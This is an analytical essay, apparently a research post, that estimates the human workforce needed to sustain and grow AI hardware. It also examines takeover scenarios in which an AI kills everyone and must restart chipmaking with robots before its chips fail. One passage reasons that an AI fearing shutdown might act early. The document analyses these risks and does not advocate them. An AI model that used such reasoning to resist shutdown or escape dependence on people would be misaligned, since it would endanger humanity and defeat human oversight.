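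| 30 GW | 37,500 (12,000 to 105,000) | 1.07 million (0.23 to 1.15) | 1.22 million (0.30 to 1.36) | 1.82 million (0.64 to 2.28) |

The lower ends use the low values of o, b and c and the stripped-down chain. They are a little too low for any real fleet because they combine a value of o that assumes solar power with a value of b that assumes gas. The middle estimates lie near the upper ends because both use an F of one million.

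In the run-down scenario, only operating workers count, so the total rises in step with gigawatts.

A constant fleet of 30 GW needs only about 7 percent more people than one of 1 GW. At 10 GW, F makes up 98 percent of the total. A constant fleet therefore needs far fewer people per gigawatt as its size increases, from a million at 1 GW to about 36,000 at 30 GW.

A growing fleet's workforce depends on its growth rate as well as its size. Each extra ten percentage points of yearly growth takes 25,000 more builders at 10 GW and 75,000 more at 30 GW. If a fleet doubles every year, builders outnumber the million people in F once the fleet passes about 38 GW. The world's AI fleet is probably around 44 GW and has been roughly doubling each year, so construction may already be the largest part of its workforce.

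### Suppliers, shops and schools

Economists estimate how many other jobs depend on an industry with input-output models. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, trace the method to work that Wassily Leontief published in 1941. It starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output. If A is that table and y is what the final customers buy, then the total output x of all industries is

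**x = y + Ay + A²y + … = (I − A)⁻¹y**

where I is the identity matrix. If y is an order for chips, Ay is what the chipmaker buys to fill it, A²y is what those suppliers buy, and so on. If every industry spent 40 cents of each dollar on goods from other industries, a dollar of chips would require 1 / (1 − 0.4), or $1.67, of output across the economy. Multiplying each industry's output by its workers per dollar converts the result into jobs.

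A Type I multiplier covers only jobs in the industry and its suppliers, while a Type II multiplier adds induced jobs, which exist because those workers spend their wages on groceries, rent and doctors.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* estimates both kinds of job for 179 US industries.

| For every 100 direct jobs in | Supplier jobs | Induced jobs |
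|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 93 | 99 |
| Construction | 88 | 90 |
| Data processing and hosting | 337 | 233 |
| Electric power | 399 | 165 |

Power and data hosting have high multipliers because a small number of workers run a lot of expensive equipment that other people made. By these figures, 100 workers at electric utilities correspond to 664 jobs in the whole economy.

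Multiplying the scenario totals by these figures would count many people twice, because F already includes the chip factories' suppliers and b already includes the factories that make electrical equipment. Only the induced jobs are not already counted. In chips and construction, there is about one induced job for every two direct and supplier jobs. Adding these jobs would raise the total for doubling 10 GW from 1.27 million to about 1.9 million.

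That ratio is a weak basis for estimating how many people it takes to support a worker. It rests mainly on an assumption, which the Economic Policy Institute took from a review of earlier research, that a worker with average pay supports half a job by spending wages. The assumption is useful for estimating how many jobs disappear when a factory closes. But people who lose their wages still need food, so the number of jobs lost is smaller than the number it takes to support them. The figures are also rough. For construction, the institute's summary table lists 138 induced jobs, while its detailed table lists 90.

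The supplier figures are too high for very profitable industries. The institute treats all the income that goes to an industry's owners as money needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines, so a very profitable industry appears to wear out a lot of equipment. Companies that license patents and trademarks own little machinery, yet the institute assigns them 4,375 supplier jobs for every 100 direct ones. The same method would exaggerate the labor behind Nvidia's chips.

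Published multipliers for the chip industry also differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025) reports a quarter of a million direct jobs in the US industry and over a million indirect ones. That is more than four indirect jobs for each direct job, compared with 1.9 in the institute's table.

Bess and Ambargis note that many people regard input-output results as upper bounds, because the models assume that an industry can always find more workers and that it needs them in proportion to its output. Their example is an amusement park that sells more tickets after installing a roller coaster but doesn't need more staff. For a small AI fleet, however, assuming fixed proportions gives too low an estimate, because it leaves out the minimum crews represented by F.

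### A society that supports its own workers

A simpler calculation suits a self-contained society better. Suppose it takes a fraction s of one person's full-time work to supply each worker and that worker's family with food, housing, medical care, transport and everything else they use. The people who do this work need supplies too, so a core of N workers requires

**N(1 + s + s² + …) = N / (1 − s)**

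workers in total.

| Labor to support each worker (s) | Run-down, 10 GW | Constant, 10 GW | Doubling, 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | 5.1 million | 6.4 million |
| 0.95 | 250,000 | 20 million | 25 million |

In each scenario, s is the share of workers who support everybody, and the rest make and run AI hardware. The rest are half of all workers when s is 0.5, but only one in twenty when s is 0.95.

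Even at the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted only about 40 percent of its output to the war, so s was about 0.6. People might live on much less than Americans did then, which would lower s. But a small society would lose economies of scale. A plant that makes tractors or antibiotics needs a minimum crew, as a chip factory does, so s probably rises as the society shrinks. A reasonable middle guess for s is 0.8, which gives about five million workers for a constant fleet of 10 GW.

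Training new workers adds to the core workforce. The science fiction writer Charles Stross pointed out in 2010 that a specialty with 500 people has to train 20 new ones a year, assuming 25-year careers. At that rate, a chip supply chain of one million people needs 40,000 recruits a year. If each trains for five years and every ten trainees need an instructor, the chain needs another 220,000 people, counting both trainees and instructors. Most of this training could be skipped if the existing fleet were left to run down and lasted only a decade or so.

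### What Cotra, Lee and Stross counted

Several people have guessed the total without adding up jobs. Their guesses differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because the guesses are for different societies.

| Guess | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Tens of millions | People needed to sustain today's AI |
| Lee | Tens of millions | People with cameras and earpieces in a society that an AI directs |
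| Cotra, with robots | Thousands | People who fill the gaps left by millions of robots |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Everyone in a society that maintains the technology of 2010 |

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee don't list the jobs behind their figures. Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems, which leaves open how long the effect may take to appear and whether farmers count.

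It is also unclear which AI systems she means. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of all those sold. Which systems she means hardly affects the workforce needed to keep the fleet at a constant size, because a fifth of the chips needs nearly the same supply chain as all of them.

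A fleet of 44 GW that doubles in a year needs about 2.2 million people at the middle values, or 11 million if s is 0.8. Cotra's guess therefore fits the calculation if she includes the people who support the workers, but is about ten times too high if she doesn't. Her guess would fit more easily with a larger F. The SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of a chip industry association, reports a projection that the industry will need 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030, although the regions on its map add up to only 2.2 million. If AI depended on all 2.6 million, the direct total would be 3.8 million, and the total with support would be 19 million.

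Lee's figure already includes the supporting workers, since the people with earpieces would make up the whole society. A total of tens of millions then corresponds to an s of about 0.95 or more, which is close to how people live now. He rejects much smaller numbers because an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use today's unreliable robots and constantly repair or replace them. Later in the conversation, he says he doesn't know whether the number is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

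Cotra agrees that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but disagrees about how many of them have to be human. Lee expects robots to do 99 percent of many jobs but thinks a person would still have to be at each mine or telephone pole to do the last 1 percent.

If robots did 99 percent of the work in a supply chain of one million people, and the remaining work could be pooled across sites, 10,000 people would be enough. But if each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers still needed one person on site at all hours, which takes five people per post, those posts alone would require about 25,000 people. Counting every mine, power station and warehouse would push the total much higher. Cotra's figure of "thousands" would require many sites to have no human posts.

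In "Insufficient Data", a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Stross asks a broader question about the minimum number of people needed to maintain the current level of technological civilization. His upper bound of a billion, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. For his lower bound of 100 million, he cites the number of specialties involved. Civil aviation alone might employ half a million people, and raw materials range from crude oil to yttrium.

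The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same post that a world of a billion people, mostly from the richer countries, might be about 15 percent poorer per person than the world of 2010. He expected smaller economies to have more trouble covering their fixed costs, the same problem that creates F.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), tests Stross's upper bound against history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. He points out that the rich countries of the OECD had fewer than a billion people until 1980, yet supplied nearly everything a modern economy needed apart from some raw materials. He also estimates that about 600 million people could run an economy like that of the United States today, including the people abroad who make its imports and those who serve these workers. The estimate assumes 400 million Americans, but the actual number is nearer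 340 million. Both figures are upper bounds, because they show that a population was large enough but don't rule out a smaller one. One commenter on the post guesses that with the right automation, 500,000 to a million people could be enough.

Stross's figure of 100 million people includes children and retirees. If half of the 100 million work, that is 50 million workers, compared with about five million for a constant 10 GW fleet. Much of the gap is probably real, because an AI has no use for most of what a civilization produces. But it is hard to know what an AI could do without. It wouldn't need holiday flights, for instance, but it would still need air freight, because ASML delivers its lithography machines by air.

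### Whether the AI could direct them all

An organization of ten million people would be nearly five times the size of the world's largest employer, which Denain and colleagues note has 2.1 million employees. Directing them would take comparatively little computing power, about 1 GW for instructions in words or 7 GW for robots with live video.

01.me estimates the number of digital workers worldwide at 6.8 million based on GPUs, about 8 million based on revenue, and 15.4 million based on electricity. The first two would be too few to direct ten million people. But 01.me also says that a digital worker may produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person, and directing people consists largely of producing text.

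*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* warns that energy could become a serious bottleneck if useful work takes many more tokens than expected. But even at the high end of Epoch AI's interval, directing ten million people in words would take 17 GW, well below the total for the world's AI compute.

At the central estimate, industry is the tighter limit. Using another gigawatt to direct people adds only about 5,000 workers to a total of a million, and more computing power doesn't reduce the number of steps in chipmaking.

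### Inputs that could overturn the totals

The table shows how the totals for a 10 GW fleet change when one input moves and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input that changes | Constant fleet | Doubling in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 million | 1.27 million |
| o at 400 or 3,500 | 1.01 or 1.05 million | 1.26 or 1.30 million |
| b at 12,000 or 35,000 | 1.02 or 1.03 million | 1.14 or 1.38 million |
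| c at 7,000 or 30,000 | No change | No change |
| F at 200,000 or 2.6 million | 0.22 or 2.62 million | 0.47 or 2.87 million |
| Support included, s at 0.5 or 0.95 | 2.0 or 20 million | 2.5 or 25 million |

Almost all the uncertainty in the result for a constant fleet comes from F and s, which nobody has measured. Better staffing data from data centers or a better value for c would barely change the result. The replacement rate for chips has no effect, because an owner who replaced only dead chips, at 5 percent a year, would still need the whole chain.

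For a constant fleet of 10 GW, the number of chips would affect the total only if F fell to about 30,000. Below that level, the total would rise with gigawatts in every scenario, and sustaining a small fleet would take few people. Simpler chips and more automation both lower F. Inexperienced workers raise it, because a chain that lost its experts would need more people to make the same number of working chips.

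The run-down total could also be much too low, because the power supply may need a minimum workforce however few customers it has. The middle value of o counts only a proportional share of the people who deliver natural gas. About 250,000 people work in US gas transmission and distribution, and if that network couldn't shrink along with the number of customers, running 10 GW on gas would take around 260,000 people instead of 12,500. Keeping the fleet constant would then take about five times as many workers as running it, instead of eighty times as many. A fleet with its own solar panels and batteries wouldn't depend on the gas network and might need only 4,000 operating workers.

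A price-based estimate of the labor needed for growth is much higher. Dylan Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt data center at roughly $50 billion, and the Economic Policy Institute estimates that each million dollars of semiconductor output supports 5.7 direct and supplier jobs. At that rate, $50 billion would pay for 285,000 person-years per gigawatt, about seven times the 40,000 from b and c combined. Doubling a 10 GW fleet would take nearly 3 million people instead of 1.27 million.

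The price-based figure is probably far too high. Much of the $50 billion is profit, and the institute's method converts part of that profit into machine-building jobs that don't exist. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Nvidia earns about $160 billion a year from chips that use only a small fraction of the $100 billion TSMC invested over three years. The hours worked in Abilene also support the lower figure, at least for construction. But b and c both depend on an assumed $500,000 of sales per factory worker. If the real figure were half that, each gigawatt would take about 60,000 person-years instead of 40,000.

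## Whether an AI could run on existing hardware first and expand later

Operating existing chips takes far fewer workers than supplying new ones, so an AI with enough capable robots to operate them could keep running for years without people. To continue beyond the life of those chips, it would have to restart chipmaking before too many of them failed.

### The argument that the AI would doom itself

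AI Impacts examines a scenario from the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which humanity loses to an AI so completely that everyone on Earth falls over dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would probably die too, for these reasons:

- AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run and repair.
- GPUs last about five to seven years.
- Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step.
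- Much of the knowledge in that chain is in the minds of engineers, who gained it through apprenticeship and experience.
- An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.

An AI that killed everyone would cut off its own power and its supply of chips. AI Impacts compares this to a murder-suicide.

A well-maintained fleet of chips would probably last more than seven years, but the argument requires only that chips eventually fail. The premise that an AI would have long-term goals is less certain. AI Impacts doesn't think it's obvious, though it points out that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seek power.

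AI Impacts argues that although a capable AI might learn all the jobs in the supply chain, it would be risking its future on untested skills unless it practiced first. People would also notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it hiding its intentions. One commenter objects that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't seriously consider how the AI could solve them.

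A reader of a reposted version, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), makes the more basic objection that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have made itself independent beforehand. If so, the argument doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, but it does mean a lot of automation has to come first.

### How long the AI would have to restart chipmaking

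Another reader of the repost suggests that the AI might have enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and expand it. It wouldn't need working chip factories on the first day, as long as it had them in time. Its survival would then depend on one condition:

**time to restart chipmaking < useful life of the existing fleet**

The fleet doesn't have to stay at full size, only large enough for the work the AI needs it to do. If the failure rate starts at h and rises by a each year, a fleet of P₀ gigawatts shrinks to the necessary size, Pₙ, after

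**(√(h² + 2a ln(P₀/Pₙ)) − h) / a**

years. The table applies this formula to the short, middle and long cases for how fast chips fail.

| Fleet at the start | Work it has to support | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's 44 GW | Directing ten million robots with live video, plus frontier research (11 GW) | 8 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| The world's 44 GW | Directing ten million robots with live video (7 GW) | 10 years | 15 years | 22 years |
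| One site of 1.7 GW | Directing ten million bodies in words (1 GW) | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |

These figures assume that robots salvage parts and keep the power on at every site. Doing this for the world's whole fleet would take about as much labor as 55,000 people provide.

The time to restart chipmaking is harder to estimate. The fabs would still be standing, so the AI wouldn't need the two to three years it takes to build one. But photoresist would spoil within about a year, so the AI would have to restart some chemical plants before the fabs. It would also have to relearn what the engineers knew, which could take several years if it had complete records, or decades if Lee is right. In the middle case, an AI that took ten years to restart chipmaking would succeed with the whole world's fleet but fail with a single site.

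If better software halved the computation needed for the same work, the single site would last about 11 years in the middle case instead of 6.

Simpler chipmaking could also help. One participant in an online forum debate suggests electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons. It is much too slow for today's chip companies, but an AI that didn't need to make a profit could build enormous numbers of the machines. The AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals and all the other steps in a fab.

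### How fast factories could make robots

With no people left, robots would have to do all the physical work in the chip supply chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) estimates how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It compares robots with goods for which demand surged in the past, then checks what factories and suppliers could deliver.

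Most of the comparisons come from wars. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier became 2.2 times as large. The multiplier for Soviet tank production became 1.4 times as large. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

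Denain and Rivière apply the range of 1.4 to 2.2 to a surge starting at the end of 2027. They assume that factories will by then be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year and doubling output every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. The surge would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

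The check on factories and suppliers gives lower numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the study's humanoid design needs six, so current supply would allow only 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers don't require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make 10 to 30 times as many if demand surged.

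| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Clearly achievable per year by the end of 2030 | Plausible with faster expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

If humanoid robot production rose steadily from 200,000 to 10 million a year, factories would have made about 7.5 million robots by the end of 2030 and would pass 10 million in total a few months later. If production leveled off at 3 million a year, the total would not reach 10 million until about 2033.

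These rates depend on human workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers throughout, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up later growth. An AI that lost its human workers early would have to start with whatever robots people had already made.

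Humanoid production has kept up with the trend so far in 2026. If production doubled every six months, it would rise from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026, with about 21,000 made in the first half. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that more than 22,000 shipped in that half. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports more than 40,000, a figure from a Chinese industry group that didn't explain how it counted.

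Other figures point to fast growth. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree had made about 18,000 humanoids in total by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

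### Starting with a few dozen robots

An AI might not need millions of robots at first. One forum participant guesses that the minimum would be a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people.

Three dozen robots seem about right for running a modest site. If a robot works 120 hours a week and spends the rest charging or under repair, it does the work of three full-time people, so three dozen robots replace about 108 people. At 400 workers per gigawatt, the low estimate for a highly automated site with its own solar power, they could operate about 0.27 GW, enough for nearly 3 million digital workers.

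The robot factory needs more labor. According to Denain and Rivière, Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its factory in the United States, and make up to 10,000 humanoids a year. Replacing the staff would take about 170 robots, and other factories would still have to supply motors and reducers. A few dozen robots could instead build new ones slowly with parts salvaged from abandoned machines, which would be plentiful with everybody dead.

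Another participant in the forum debates thinks the machines would decay long before the AI recovered. The participant expects power plants to break down within weeks or months, and thinks AI systems would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could make robots on their own again. But the same participant agreed that an AI running only on off-grid solar panels could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

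The disagreement was therefore mostly about electricity. A site with its own solar panels and a stock of spare parts could keep running for the first few years, but it would still need new chips before its existing ones failed.

### Why Cotra says ten years and Lee says fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

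Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their ability to think, not by their bodies. Once AI systems can handle every step of their own production, she expects companies to put them to work within a couple of years, because the AI industry adopts new technology quickly and faces little regulation. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip robots and develop small self-replicating machines closer to living cells. Lee thinks this could take decades of research.

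Lee's first doubt is about robotic hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is easier for a robot because it is mostly physics. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost.

Lee also expects practical problems to slow the spread of robots even after the technology works. Six years before the conversation, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and their maker has grown a lot since then, but they are still not everywhere. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

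This is mostly consistent with Epoch AI's study. At 10 million humanoids a year, making 100 million takes ten years. The larger disagreement is about when the capable prototype will exist and how long each robot will last.

Lee compares robots with the human body, which can work for decades, but robots wouldn't have to last nearly that long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. An AI without people would care about labor instead of money. Suppose making a robot and all its parts takes 400 hours of work. This is an assumption, based on $150,000 of output per worker per year. If robots do all that work themselves and each works 120 hours a week, the share of their labor that goes to replacing worn-out robots is:

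| How long a robot lasts | Labor spent on replacing robots |
|---|---|
| One week | More than all of it |
| One month | 77% |
| Three months | 26% |
| One year | 6% |
| Five years | 1% |

Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Such robots would be useless if the factory had to replace the whole robot each time. If another robot could fit a new motor in two hours, weekly breakdowns would take up less than 2 percent of robot labor. But ten million robots would need about 520 million new parts a year, compared with the roughly 17 million precision reducers the world makes annually. Robots that last a year, or that need a new part every few months, would probably be good enough.

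Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots aren't amazing. The 2026 shipments are some evidence of such a rise, but Denain and Rivière note that most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. 廖 describes factory work that is still on trial production lines. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough, which Lee also wants to see.

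Cotra's forecast for thinking looks stronger than her forecast for physical work, since AI agents already do a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Ten years seems short for replacing every worker in chipmaking, where each wafer takes months to make and thousands of suppliers have to keep up. But if robots become capable in the next few years, factories could then make millions of them quickly, judging by Epoch AI's figures, so fifty years seems long.

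### People working under an AI's direction

People could also keep doing the physical work while an AI told them what to do. Cotra and Lee agree that this would be possible well before full self-sufficiency. Lee thinks it could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to accept it.

AI guidance would reduce training time more than the number of workers needed. Electricians train for years, but a person with no training might be able to replace a breaker if an AI explained each step. Someone would still have to be there to do the work. The AI would also have to know the job, so this wouldn't help with problems in a fab that only its engineers understand.

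If those engineers stayed at work, chipmaking would never stop. It wouldn't matter how fast the existing chips wore out, and the AI could learn from the experts for as long as necessary. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that the AI would need the least time and resources to become self-sufficient if it kept some people around, possibly for generations.

An AI would need a great many people to cooperate to do this. AI Impacts argues that persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group, because the experts are spread around the world. But most of them already work for wages and might continue if their daily work changed little.

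### Why a thousand workers would be more dangerous than a million

A million workers spread over thousands of companies would have power over an AI that needed them, because the AI would eventually run out of chips if many of them stopped work. A thousand workers are only one in every eight million people. Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, willing or coerced people could be enough to support an AI takeover.

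Lee doubts that the number can fall that far, because people would still have to do the last 1 percent of the work at many scattered sites. He expects companies to keep pairing simple, durable machines with people, such as a robot bolted to a factory floor with a worker who brings it parts.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how long each site can wait for help. Suppose an automated supply chain has 100,000 sites, and each needs a person for one day a month, including travel. About 5,500 traveling workers, each working 220 days a year, could cover them. If every site needed someone present at all hours, the supply chain would need 500,000 workers, or five per site. Spare machines and larger stocks of parts would let sites wait longer, so an AI could need fewer people even if robots never learned the last 1 percent of the work.

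Redesigning the equipment would also help. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Such changes would be practical in a new data center but much harder in an old mine.

### Which workforce automation is likely to shrink first

Companies have more to gain from automating construction and manufacturing than from automating data center operations. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, the 800 people in a one-gigawatt data center cost $80 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $50 billion it takes to build the site. Building the site, its power supply and their equipment takes 25,000 person-years of labor per gigawatt, which costs about $2.5 billion at the same rate. Labor shortages also delay many projects. Denain and Rivière expect logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing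 to be among the first uses for capable robots, partly because this work doesn't require much dexterity. Server assembly might fit this description, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the labor in making chips and servers for each new gigawatt.

Robots may therefore replace more builders and factory workers than data center technicians in the next few years. But data center operations will probably be the first to need no people. The work takes place in a small number of modern buildings with nearly identical racks, and owners can design new halls for robots. If each robot did the work of three people, operating the world's 44 GW would take about 18,000 robots, fewer than manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. Today's robots can't do the work, but once they can, supplying enough of them would not be a serious obstacle.

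Power supply would be slower to automate because crews have to reach grid and pipeline equipment spread over a whole region. Sites with their own solar panels and batteries would be an exception.

The minimum workforce for chipmaking will probably shrink last. It includes specialists at thousands of suppliers, many of whom make only a few parts a year, so a company has little to gain from developing a robot for any one of these jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, because the same robot could learn many rare tasks. Until then, AI systems might be able to run for years without people but not to replace their own chips. The useful life of their existing hardware would then matter much more than it does now.

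### What the dependence protects people from

An AI trying to survive has a strong reason not to kill the workers it needs. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a scientist at the research organization RAND, lists four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human support.

This protection depends on the AI's judgment. An AI might wrongly believe it could restart chipmaking in time, not care whether it survived, or think waiting was riskier. An AI that expected a 60 percent chance of restarting chipmaking in time would still prefer to act early if it saw more than a 40 percent chance that people would shut it down if it waited. One reader of the repost worries that a weaker AI might cause a disaster without thinking ahead, then try to contact the people who maintain it and get no answer.

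Dependence on human workers does much less to prevent an AI from taking power, as Cotra grants. AI systems in control would have a reason to keep their workers alive, but no reason to give them any say in how the world is run.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also distinguishes takeover from extinction. It estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. These are rough personal guesses. The post suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period.

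Most of the extinction risk in that estimate comes later. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15 percent, for instance if AI-run industry made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to avoid this, but only until robots could do the workers' jobs.
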